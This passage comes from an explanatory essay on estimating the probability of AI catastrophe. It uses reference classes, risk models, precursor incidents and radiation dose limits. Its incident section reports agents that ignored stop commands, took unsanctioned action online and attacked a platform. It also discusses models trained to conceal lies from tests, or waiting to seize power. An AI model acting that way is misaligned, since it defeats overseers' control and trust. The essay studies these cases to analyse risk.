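Different ways of combining the classes gave probabilities of extinction by 2070 between one in 10,000 and one in six. Freitas-Groff calls the project rough and describes these probabilities as *priors*, or starting points to adjust in light of other arguments.

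Some of the entries look like counts but depend heavily on judgement. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the figure for inventions comes from a formula that gives an estimate of 0.5/(n + 1) after n threatening inventions and no extinction. Seven inventions give about 6% and eighty give about 0.6%, close to the two ends of the range in the table. Someone has to decide which inventions looked threatening in their day and which formula to use, and an equally standard one, 1/(n + 2), roughly doubles both results. The figure for AI systems so far comes from something like the asteroid method, extending the severity of recorded AI incidents to one that kills everybody, and Freitas-Groff calls the fit poor. The class of consumer products includes the American standard for acceptable cancer risk, which is a level that regulators tolerate, whereas the rest of the class records how often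 products actually fail.

A critic can call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low probability. Someone who compares AI with the arrival of humans among other animals will worry much more than someone who compares it with asteroids.

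The top of the range is about 1,700 times the bottom. A regulator who had set a limit of 1% could not use the range to decide whether AI was above or below the limit. The regulator also could not use it to tell a careful developer from a careless one, because every developer's system would fall in the same classes. Someone who is confident of an extreme probability, such as one in a billion or 90%, should still explain why all these comparisons mislead. But the range challenges such estimates only mildly, because its bottom is an average, not a minimum. Some individual entries were zero, and Freitas-Groff replaced them with the next-lowest value before averaging.

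### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Suppose that a developer one day produces a careful argument that its system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues point out that such a figure is conditional on the argument being sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

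In their example, an argument yields a one in a billion probability of catastrophe. The chance that the argument is seriously flawed is one in 1,000, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. Multiplying these two chances gives one in a million for the second half of the formula. The overall probability is therefore about a thousand times the stated one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

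One chance in a thousand of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model's estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received the scrutiny given to the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts make such mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

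Physicists had to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event when critics feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from an American collider below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about thirty steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. For the Large Hadron Collider in Europe, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small. The physicists who studied black holes at the European collider gave three independent arguments, which helps because the conclusion is wrong only if all three fail.

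If a middling estimate is wrong, the true risk could as easily be lower as higher. When the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion, but it could be higher by far more. The formula barely affects current forecasts for AI, since an additional one in 100,000 makes no practical difference to 10%. It matters to anyone who would apply aviation's value of one in a billion to AI, because a developer could calculate a risk that low long before anyone should believe it.

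The American collider's safety case also contained a flaw that nobody noticed until the machine had run for five years. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years and the Earth is still here. But nobody could observe that their own planet had been destroyed. If a thousand inhabited planets each had a 50% chance of destruction every century, about one would remain after ten centuries. Its inhabitants would see a perfect safety record, just as they would on a planet that had never been in danger. This is an *observation selection effect*. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed it out in 2005 and corrected for it using a model of when planets form. If destruction were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so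 the flaw had not hidden a large risk.

The same effect weakens any argument that AI must be safe because no technology has yet killed everyone, and it applies equally to the clean records behind the formula for threatening inventions. The effect applies fully only to extinction, because people who had permanently lost power to AI systems would still be alive to notice.

### Forecasts since 2022

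The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 short-term questions that had resolved, out of the tournament's 172. The forecasters had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6%. Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' views of long-term risk, so the scores do not support the conclusion that the experts were also closer to the truth about extinction.

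Newer surveys mostly ask about smaller disasters. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves up to 2030. With slow progress, the median was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, it was 1%, 5% and 10% for the same years. These figures are not forecasts of extinction, because a catastrophe of this size could leave some seven billion survivors. Combining them into one overall probability requires an estimate of how likely rapid progress is.

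A panel of 272 experts assembled by researchers at MIT gave figures that sound far more alarming. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. But "catastrophic" covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains. A series of cyberattacks that caused large enough losses would count even if nobody died. The two surveys can both be right, and neither is much help in estimating the probability of a whole-population catastrophe.

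The best-known recent figure does concern extinction. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans, adding: "I personally think it is greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026).

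Hubinger's 10% over ten years averages about 1% a year. The median superforecaster's 0.38% by 2100 averages about 0.005% a year, some two hundred times less. Hubinger knows current systems from the inside and spoke after four more years of rapid progress, so there is reason to take the higher figure seriously, but it is still one person's degree of belief. Hubinger's stated reason, that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI, explains the worry but not why the number should be 10% rather than 2% or 40%.

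### Building a probability out of scenarios

Some researchers break the estimate into steps instead of asking for the whole probability at once. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as setting out the steps that lead from a source of danger to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe the results are. Engineers do something similar when they combine the failure rates of an aircraft's components. A neural network has no such components to test one by one, so *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks assessors to choose broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

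*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt so far, and presents the nine models of cyberattack risk mentioned earlier. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. In an invented example, 100 gangs each attempt ten attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed and each success does $200,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high.

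Murray and colleagues recruited nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They asked them what would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular test problems. The experts gave a best guess and a range for each factor, discussed their reasons and then estimated again. For the full set of scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

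Expected losses came out higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. They fell in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, partly because the language model estimated that AI tools would hinder the attackers. The fall was also partly an artefact, because the language model gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the rare, very costly attacks that had raised the average. In the ransomware scenario that human experts also estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its figures for quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They hope that publishing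 them will let critics identify the step they disagree with, which they couldn't do if given only a final figure such as "10%".

These models start from known attacks. Loss of control has no such starting point, so first estimates of it must rely heavily on expert judgement, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out. Dividing that judgement into steps does not make it less subjective, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps can magnify small disagreements. If a route to catastrophe has six steps, an expert who gives each step a 50% chance gets an overall probability of 1.6%, while one who gives each 80% gets 26%. A missing step or an overlooked route would also change the answer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on what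 counts as state-of-the-art AI risk modelling, although the European code of practice already requires developers to use it.

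## Small harms as warnings, and failures that cannot be repeated

AI has not caused a catastrophe, but it causes smaller harms every day. These might supply some of the evidence that forecasts and risk models lack, if small failures help to predict large ones. Whether they do is a separate question from whether anyone could correct the mistake after a large failure, though people often confuse the two. A factory explosion may follow years of obvious warnings, and the company may still be able to rebuild. A disaster that nobody survives could also follow many warnings, or none.

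### Shared causes

A *precursor* is a smaller failure or near miss that shares causes with a larger accident and can warn of it. Airlines, for example, analyse data from every flight to find runway approaches that are becoming too fast or poorly aligned before one of them ends in a crash, as Higgins explains in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*. Precursors can also support a number. If an accident happens only when a precursor occurs and the remaining safeguards then fail,

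rate of accidents = rate of precursors × probability that the remaining safeguards fail.

Suppose a refinery valve sticks ten times a year, and the alarm and the operators together fail to deal with one stuck valve in 1,000. The refinery should expect an accident from this cause about once a century. Engineers can estimate that rate without waiting a century, because they can count stuck valves within a year and test the alarm separately.

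The best-known version of the idea is Heinrich's triangle. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury there are 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. His ratio described similar accidents. Someone who slips on the same wet step 330 times may be unhurt 300 times, slightly hurt 29 times and break a hip once, because the cause is the same each time and the severity of the injury depends on luck. The ratio gives no reason to expect that preventing slips will also prevent explosions, though many safety managers concluded from it that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion.

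BP made roughly this mistake at its American refineries. On 23 March 2005 an accident at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review. The resulting Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and other faults that can release dangerous materials or energy. BP had emphasised personal safety, and its injury rates had improved. The panel found that BP mistook this improvement for a sign of acceptable process safety, which created "a false sense of confidence".

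In a hypothetical example, a refinery has 200 personal injuries and 10 dangerous leaks in a year. It buys better boots and handrails, and the next year it has 100 injuries and 12 leaks. Total incidents have fallen by 47%, but if each leak is as dangerous as before, the risk of an explosion has risen by 20%.

The panel's finding is about how BP judged safety across five refineries, because the panel was not asked to find the cause of the Texas City accident. The finding also suggests where BP could have found better warnings. At every refinery, the panel saw instances of people tolerating serious deviations from safe practice, and BP's systems did not ensure that near misses were investigated on time. The Chemical Safety Board later called on BP to improve its incident reporting and use new indicators of safety.

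### Which AI incidents are precursors

Reported AI incidents are becoming more common. The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. The monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026.

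Neither count gives an accident rate, because neither measures how much people use AI. The database's total rose by 55% in 2025, but if AI use grew by more than that, reported incidents per use fell. The OECD notes that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news, although news coverage is a poor measure of use.

The counts also depend on what editors look for. The database added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 between May and July. But Atherton, who compiles the roundups, warns against treating the later entries as a measure of how often harms occurred. Some describe events from years earlier, and a cluster comes from Kosovo because Atherton searched the local press there.

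Sorting AI incidents by severity, as a Heinrich triangle requires, is also difficult. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

Even if the count were perfect, the causes of the incidents would matter more than the total. The table shows the four largest groups of entries from May to July and the smaller group most relevant to loss of control. The database does not classify incidents by what they have in common with a catastrophe, so the last column is a judgement.

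| Type of incident | New entries | Cause it may share with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | Criminals getting useful help from AI |
| Political influence operations | 25 | AI helping to deceive many people |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | People trusting AI output without checking it |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | Little beyond ordinary malfunction |
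| Agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 | Agents exceeding their instructions, AI-assisted attacks |

Most of these incidents are weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, just as slips and falls at a refinery are weak evidence about the risk of an explosion. Halving the number of scams that use a cloned voice to fake a daughter's kidnapping would do almost nothing to prevent an engineered epidemic. Using AI to make a weapon would require different knowledge and have to get past different safeguards. A closer precursor would be a case in which a model gave someone real help with a dangerous pathogen, even if the person never managed to make it. Invented legal citations are slightly more relevant than the scams, because unchecked trust in AI could also help a system gain power, but the connection is distant.

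The group of 11 is the most relevant, though its incidents differ in kind. In one, an AI *agent*, a system that carries out tasks by itself, reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta despite commands to stop. That resembles loss of control on a very small scale. In another, criminals allegedly used Google's Gemini to build fraudulent websites, a familiar kind of misuse.

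More serious cases came from tests and from the AI companies themselves. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The institute found 19 instances across 122 attempts and knew of no resulting harm, according to the technical paper quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). It urges caution in interpreting these instances, partly because the models were not commercially available in the configurations it tested. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Some 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board in the attack.

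Such reports are now numerous. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British monitoring project, logged more than 300 cases of AI systems escaping their users' control in July, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The project relies on users' posts on X, so publicity may account for part of the increase. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

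These incidents seem to share a cause with loss of control, because an agent did something its operators had not permitted and the safeguards did not prevent it. They show that the first step towards a catastrophe is not rare, but they provide much less information about the remaining steps. Suppose agents escape their limits in 1,000 serious incidents a year. If each incident has a one in a million chance of becoming a catastrophe, the annual risk is about 0.1%. If the chance is one in 10,000, the annual risk is nearly 10%. Engineers can test a refinery's alarm, but nobody has a comparable test of whether humanity could stop an AI system much more capable than today's, and the chance of failure probably rises as models improve. AI incidents also lack the regular pattern that lets scientists extrapolate from small asteroid impacts.

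A lack of precursors would not be very reassuring either. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A flat tyre on a moving car is evident, while a flat spare may go unnoticed until someone needs it. Developers test whether models lie, for example by simulating situations in which lying would benefit the model, and a model that lies in such a test has failed evidently. If they then train it to pass the same tests, it may become honest, or it may become better at recognising tests and concealing its lies. The number of detected lies would fall in both cases. This resembles BP's error, but here training could also make detected lies a less reliable warning of the danger.

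A sufficiently capable AI system with harmful goals might also behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding. The many incidents of 2026 are some evidence that current agents do not consistently do this, but they cannot rule it out for future agents.

Official reporting might eventually provide a better set of precursors. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The state is due to begin publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports by January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The reports themselves are closed to public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), so outside researchers may not get enough detail to identify shared causes.

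### Trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended *trial and error*, in which people try something, see what goes wrong and correct it. The opposite rule, *trial without error*, forbids trying anything without a prior guarantee that it will do no harm. Wildavsky thought this rule would make society less safe, because nobody can give such a guarantee for a new technology. People would lose the technology's benefits, including improvements in safety, and would never find out which of their fears were justified. Aviation supports his argument, since engineers have learned much of what they know from crashes.

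The philosopher Robert Goodin had argued, about nuclear power, that trial and error is suitable only if the errors are likely to be small and people can quickly recognise and correct them. A one-shot risk fails this condition by definition. After the Texas City accident, by contrast, people could investigate and change how refineries operate. Most uses of AI pose no one-shot risk, so Wildavsky's argument fully applies to them. People disagree about which trials, if any, could be exceptions.

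Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks that the exception will come with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), by which Byrnes means AI that could found and run an innovative company by itself. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026) describes how engineers build a device that has to work. They know exactly what the device should do and in what conditions, such as temperatures, vibrations and loads. They also have a model that predicts the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of its components. They then test the device. It has to pass, and the tests also have to produce many measurements that agree with the model, because a disagreement may reveal something the engineers had not thought of.

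AGI does not meet these requirements. An engineer can specify that a sensor should report a quantity every few milliseconds with noise below a certain level. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification in 1994 for running a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. Much of AGI's value would come from doing things nobody had thought to specify, in a world that AGI itself was changing. Also, nobody has a model that predicts such a system's behaviour the way an engineer's model predicts a sensor's.

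According to Byrnes, the first real test of an AGI also could not be repeated. Developers can test it in a confined setting, but there it has no opportunity to take power permanently. The first time it has that opportunity, it needs to make decisions that people are happy with.

Engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt. Byrnes's former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could test it against heat and radiation on Earth but not in the solar corona, and it worked when it got there. A system can therefore be safe on its first real use without any accident record. The engineers succeeded because they understood the component and knew a good deal about the conditions it would meet. Byrnes does not know how to understand AGI that well, but he regards that level of understanding as the minimum for having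 a chance.

One could reply that developers need to specify only what an AGI must not do. One commenter on the essay recommends the methods of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who also sat on the BP panel. Her approach starts from the outcomes to prevent and the conditions in which they could occur. If lightning must not strike a machine, for instance, its designers should keep it indoors during thunderstorms. Byrnes answers a similar objection by arguing that a capable AGI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, and that if developers could make it obey the spirit of the list, they could just tell it not to do bad things. This argument seems to overlook that some prohibitions are much easier to enforce than others. Keeping a system off the internet, for example, does not depend on its motives. But enforcing many such rules would remove much of the autonomy that makes AGI valuable.

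Another commenter suggests aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes agrees that this would be better than nothing, but compares it to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track at under ten kilometres an hour. The car may be very reliable there and still crash at high speed in cold rain.

### Gradual progress

Increasing capability gradually may not let developers avoid a single untested leap. Byrnes draws a comparison with the development of the atomic bomb, when physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If a bomb of a given size might do so, it does not help to explode one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and to continue as long as the atmosphere has not ignited. The physicists relied on calculation instead. MIRI reports that one of them, Arthur Compton, had decided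 beforehand to leave the project if the probability of ignition was above three in a million.

The analogy is convincing if each explosion reveals only whether the atmosphere ignited, but less so if instruments also measure how the surrounding air heats and cools. Physicists could then compare those measurements with their theory before trying a larger bomb. Small steps would be useful for the same reason Byrnes gives for testing components, which is that the measurements check a theory. AI developers can measure how often a model deceives its testers, but they have no accepted theory for using that rate to predict how a far more capable model would behave.

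People who are less worried argue that before any AI system can disempower everyone, weaker systems will try harmful things and partly succeed, and people will notice and respond. Events in 2026 give this argument some support. UK AISI worked with GitHub, a platform for software developers, to remove what AISI's agents had left there. By late September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A company that can stop training after a bad incident is still learning by trial and error.

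Developers can pause a system this way only while they remain in control, so such a pause is weak evidence about a system that could prevent one. The disagreement is largely about the width of the middle range, where AI systems can cause a serious disaster but not a permanent one. If they spend years in that range, and if the flaws of each generation resemble those of the next, people will have both warnings and time. If they pass through it in a few months, or behave differently once they can take control, people may learn little from earlier failures. Byrnes expects rapid change but thinks the argument holds without it, because millions of fast, cooperating AGIs would eventually face conditions very unlike any safe test.

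Some critics object that the claim "AI is different" can become impossible to refute with evidence. When someone points out that earlier technologies did not kill everyone, defenders of the claim reply that none of them was superintelligent. When someone mentions a practical obstacle, they reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would get around it. They also say that harmless current models are not counterevidence, because the danger lies in future ones. The critics add that historians with full archives still disagree about the causes of past events, so people should be very cautious about predicting an unprecedented one by argument alone.

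This objection is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of catastrophe, but not a reason to think AI is safe. The claim that AI will be like other technologies is just as hard to refute with current models. Both sides could do better by stating in advance what would change their minds. A pessimist might say which test results would show that a system was unable to take over, and an optimist might say which incidents would justify a halt. The objection applies less to Byrnes's argument than to some others, because engineers in every field face the problem that a device may behave differently outside test conditions.

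### Adding up small gambles

Even a small probability of a one-shot catastrophe becomes large if people take the risk often enough. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 50 releases a year for ten years, n is 500. The total risk is then about 5% if the risk per release is one in 10,000, 39% if it is one in 1,000, and more than 99% if it is 1%. At Compton's limit of three in a million, the total is about 0.15%. These totals exaggerate the problem for recoverable accidents, because people can investigate the first failure and lower p before the next trial, which they could not do after a whole-population catastrophe.

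The formula assumes that trials are independent, which may be false. For example, the laws of physics determine whether a particular bomb can ignite the atmosphere, so the answer is the same for every identical bomb. If physicists are 99% sure that it cannot, the first explosion carries a 1% risk, but a hundred more identical explosions add almost nothing. By contrast, a hundred independent trials with a 1% risk each would carry a total risk of 63%. AI releases are probably somewhere in between, because successive models share training methods but also gain new abilities.

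The same arithmetic applies to gradual progress. Replacing one leap that has a 10% risk with ten steps of 1% each lowers the total risk only to 9.6%. The steps help if developers learn from them. If each step halves the risk of the next, starting from 1%, the total risk is about 2%. But risk may grow with capability. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles at each step, developers have a 97% chance of getting through the first five steps safely, but only a 28% chance of getting through all ten.

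## Limits written in quantities that can be measured

If developers could measure how dangerous a model is before releasing it, they would not have to release it to find out. Even radiation and drinking-water inspectors measure only a dose or a concentration, because no instrument can detect a one in 100,000 chance of cancer. Someone has to convert the reading into a risk, and the conversion is far less certain than the reading.

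### From a reading to a risk

A *dose-response relation* is a function f that gives the probability of harm, f(x), from a measured exposure x. A regulator who has decided to tolerate a probability p can find the exposure at which f(x) = p and make that exposure the limit. The result is a *surrogate limit*, a limit on something measurable that stands in for a limit on risk. Inspectors can then check that the exposure is below the limit without having to estimate the risk of cancer.

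A drink-driving limit caps the alcohol in a driver's breath, which police can measure, rather than the chance of a crash. Researchers have compared the alcohol levels of drivers who crashed with those of drivers who did not, so they know fairly well how the chance of a crash rises with alcohol level.

For radiation, the reading is a dose, taken from a worker's badge or a monitor outside a plant. The ICRP converts dose into risk with a coefficient of about 5.5% per sievert for the general population. This is roughly the chance of a fatal cancer, with non-fatal cancers counted according to their severity. For the public limit of 1 mSv, the calculation is

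0.001 Sv × 5.5% per Sv = 0.0055%,

or about one in 18,000. Someone who received 1 mSv every year for 70 years would accumulate 70 mSv and a risk of about 0.39%. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets a similar answer. It calculates that 1 mSv a year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%, as Pappas reports.

The coefficient comes mainly from studies of survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers estimated the dose each survivor received and have followed the survivors' health for decades. The survivors received their doses almost instantly, whereas most people accumulate radiation slowly, which seems to do less damage per unit of dose. The ICRP therefore halves the slope of the line at low doses. It chose the factor of two using scientific judgement as well as data.

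Nuclear workers are a closer match for the people the limits protect, because they receive small doses over many years. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018) followed 167,003 British workers for an average of 32 years. The death rate from cancers other than leukaemia rose by 28% per sievert. If 20% of people die of cancer anyway, a 28% increase adds 5.6 percentage points, almost exactly the ICRP's coefficient.

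The close match is partly luck. The 90% range in the British study runs from 6% to 53% per sievert, which would add from 1 to 11 percentage points. *How Does Environmental and Occupational Exposure Contribute to Carcinogenesis* reports that an earlier study of 308,297 French, British and American workers found an increase of 47% per gray, which would add about 9 points. (For the radiation most of these workers received, a gray is about the same as a sievert.) The studies therefore agree only roughly on the size of the risk per sievert.

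A laboratory can measure the concentration of a chemical in drinking water, but the regulator has to assume how much people drink. WHO normally assumes a 60-kilogram adult who drinks two litres a day. In an invented example, water contains 10 micrograms per litre of a chemical that damages DNA, and a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight causes cancer in 30% of laboratory animals. The adult swallows 20 micrograms a day, or 0.00033 milligrams per kilogram, which is 1/30,000 of the animals' dose. If risk is proportional to dose, the adult's risk is 30% divided by 30,000, or one in 100,000. A regulator who tolerates that risk would set the limit at 10 micrograms per litre.

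The two limits can be compared once they are converted into probabilities. Someone who received the full 1 mSv every year for life would have a calculated cancer risk nearly 400 times WHO's level for one chemical. The gap is smaller in practice, because water can contain many such chemicals and few people receive close to 1 mSv a year from the sources the limit covers.

### Harm too rare to observe

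In the water example, a laboratory can measure 10 micrograms per litre quite accurately. The assumption that risk is proportional to dose is much harder to check. The table shows three dose-response relations that agree with the invented animal result but differ at lower doses.

| Daily dose per kilogram | Risk proportional to dose | Risk proportional to the square of dose | No risk below 0.1 mg, then a straight line |
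|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg (animals) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 mg (animals) | 3% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.00033 mg (people) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3 billion | 0 |

Researchers who gave 50 animals 1 milligram each should expect 1.5 extra cancers if there is no safe dose and 1.4 if there is one. They could not distinguish these two cases with an experiment of that size, but people who drink the water would face a small risk in the first case and none in the second.

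Evidence about radiation comes from people, but it is also weak at low doses. Among the atomic bomb survivors, cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays, roughly 100 mSv. Below that, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect, according to an ICRP passage in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule proposed in July 2026. The ICRP describes the support for a straight-line relationship between dose and risk as "considerable, although not decisive".

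The annual public limit, 1 mSv, is a hundred times lower still. If a million people each received that dose, the ICRP's coefficient predicts 55 extra cancers. About 200,000 of the million would die of cancer anyway, and that total would typically vary by about 400 by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need to compare two groups of about 800 million people each.

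The groups would also have to be almost identical in every other way. If smoking raises a person's risk of dying of cancer by ten percentage points, one extra smoker per thousand people in the exposed group would add nearly twice as many cancers as the radiation.

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term *trans-scientific* for questions of fact that can be stated precisely but that science cannot answer. His main example was the effect of low-dose radiation on mice. High-dose experiments had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double their mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to dose, 150 millirem (1.5 mSv) should raise the rate by 0.5%. Weinberg reported that checking this directly would take about 8 billion mice at the usual 95% confidence level, and 195 million even at 60%.

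Weinberg put the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident in the same category, because nobody can run a thousand reactors for 10,000 years and count the failures. The probability of an AI catastrophe seems to belong there too. Governments still have to decide such questions, and Weinberg thought scientists should make clear to them where the science ends.

### The dispute over low doses of radiation

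The *linear no-threshold* (LNT) model is the assumption that cancer risk is proportional to radiation dose all the way down to zero. Its critics point out that cells can repair damaged DNA, so a small dose may do less harm than the model predicts, or none. Some believe that small doses are good for people. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon the model for this reason. It rejected them in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence of a benefit.

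In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the LNT model and ALARA, the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The order said they lacked a "sound scientific basis" (Zhang, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, 2026). The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors, rewrote its rules that year without public rulemaking. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory published a report arguing for ending ALARA and raising the dose limits. The nuclear engineer Katy Huff disagreed, arguing that current research does not support weaker protection and that women and children could be at particular risk (American Nuclear Society, *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations*, 2026).

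The NRC's proposal of July 2026 keeps the linear no-threshold model and drops ALARA. The agency accepts that the model is uncertain at very low doses, but found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for regulatory use. It also considered setting a dose below which it would treat radiation as harmless. It decided against this partly because a 2020 analysis had concluded that any such threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, well below the 50 mSv that American workers may receive in a year.

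ALARA follows from the LNT model. If every dose carries some risk, then every reduction does some good, and operators should keep reducing doses as long as the cost is reasonable. The NRC complains that operators stopped asking what was reasonable. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist quoted by Pappas, agrees that in practice people "just drove doses as low as possible". Under the proposal, operators would not have to reduce a public dose that was already below 0.25 mSv a year. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer, points out that public doses are now well below that level but might not stay there.

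The replacement for ALARA still depends on the disputed function relating dose to cancer risk. Zhang reports that the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost for reducing doses. A person-rem is 10 mSv to one person, or 1 mSv to each of ten people. At 5.5% per sievert, avoiding one person-rem prevents 0.00055 cancers, so the figure implies spending up to about $9.5 million to prevent one cancer, or to prevent none if doses this small do no harm.

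Still, the disagreement is limited. Both sides can agree on the dose by reading the same badge, and they broadly agree about what happens at high doses, where researchers have counted the cancers. For a dose of 1 mSv, critics of the LNT model would put the risk between zero and one in 18,000. Someone who thinks the model underestimates the danger could point to the upper ends of the worker studies, which would make the risk two or three times higher. A regulator can choose a cautious value within that range, and the NRC could leave its main dose limits alone without settling the argument.

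### Compute and test scores

A similar chain for AI might start with *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Test scores would then show what the model can do, and trials with people would measure how much it helps them do something dangerous. The last step would be to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the amount of help. Loss of control would need a different third step, since it depends on what the model does by itself.

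Training compute is the closest thing in AI to a dose, because developers can count it and forecast it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and puts extra duties on its provider. Koessler and colleagues describe compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look.

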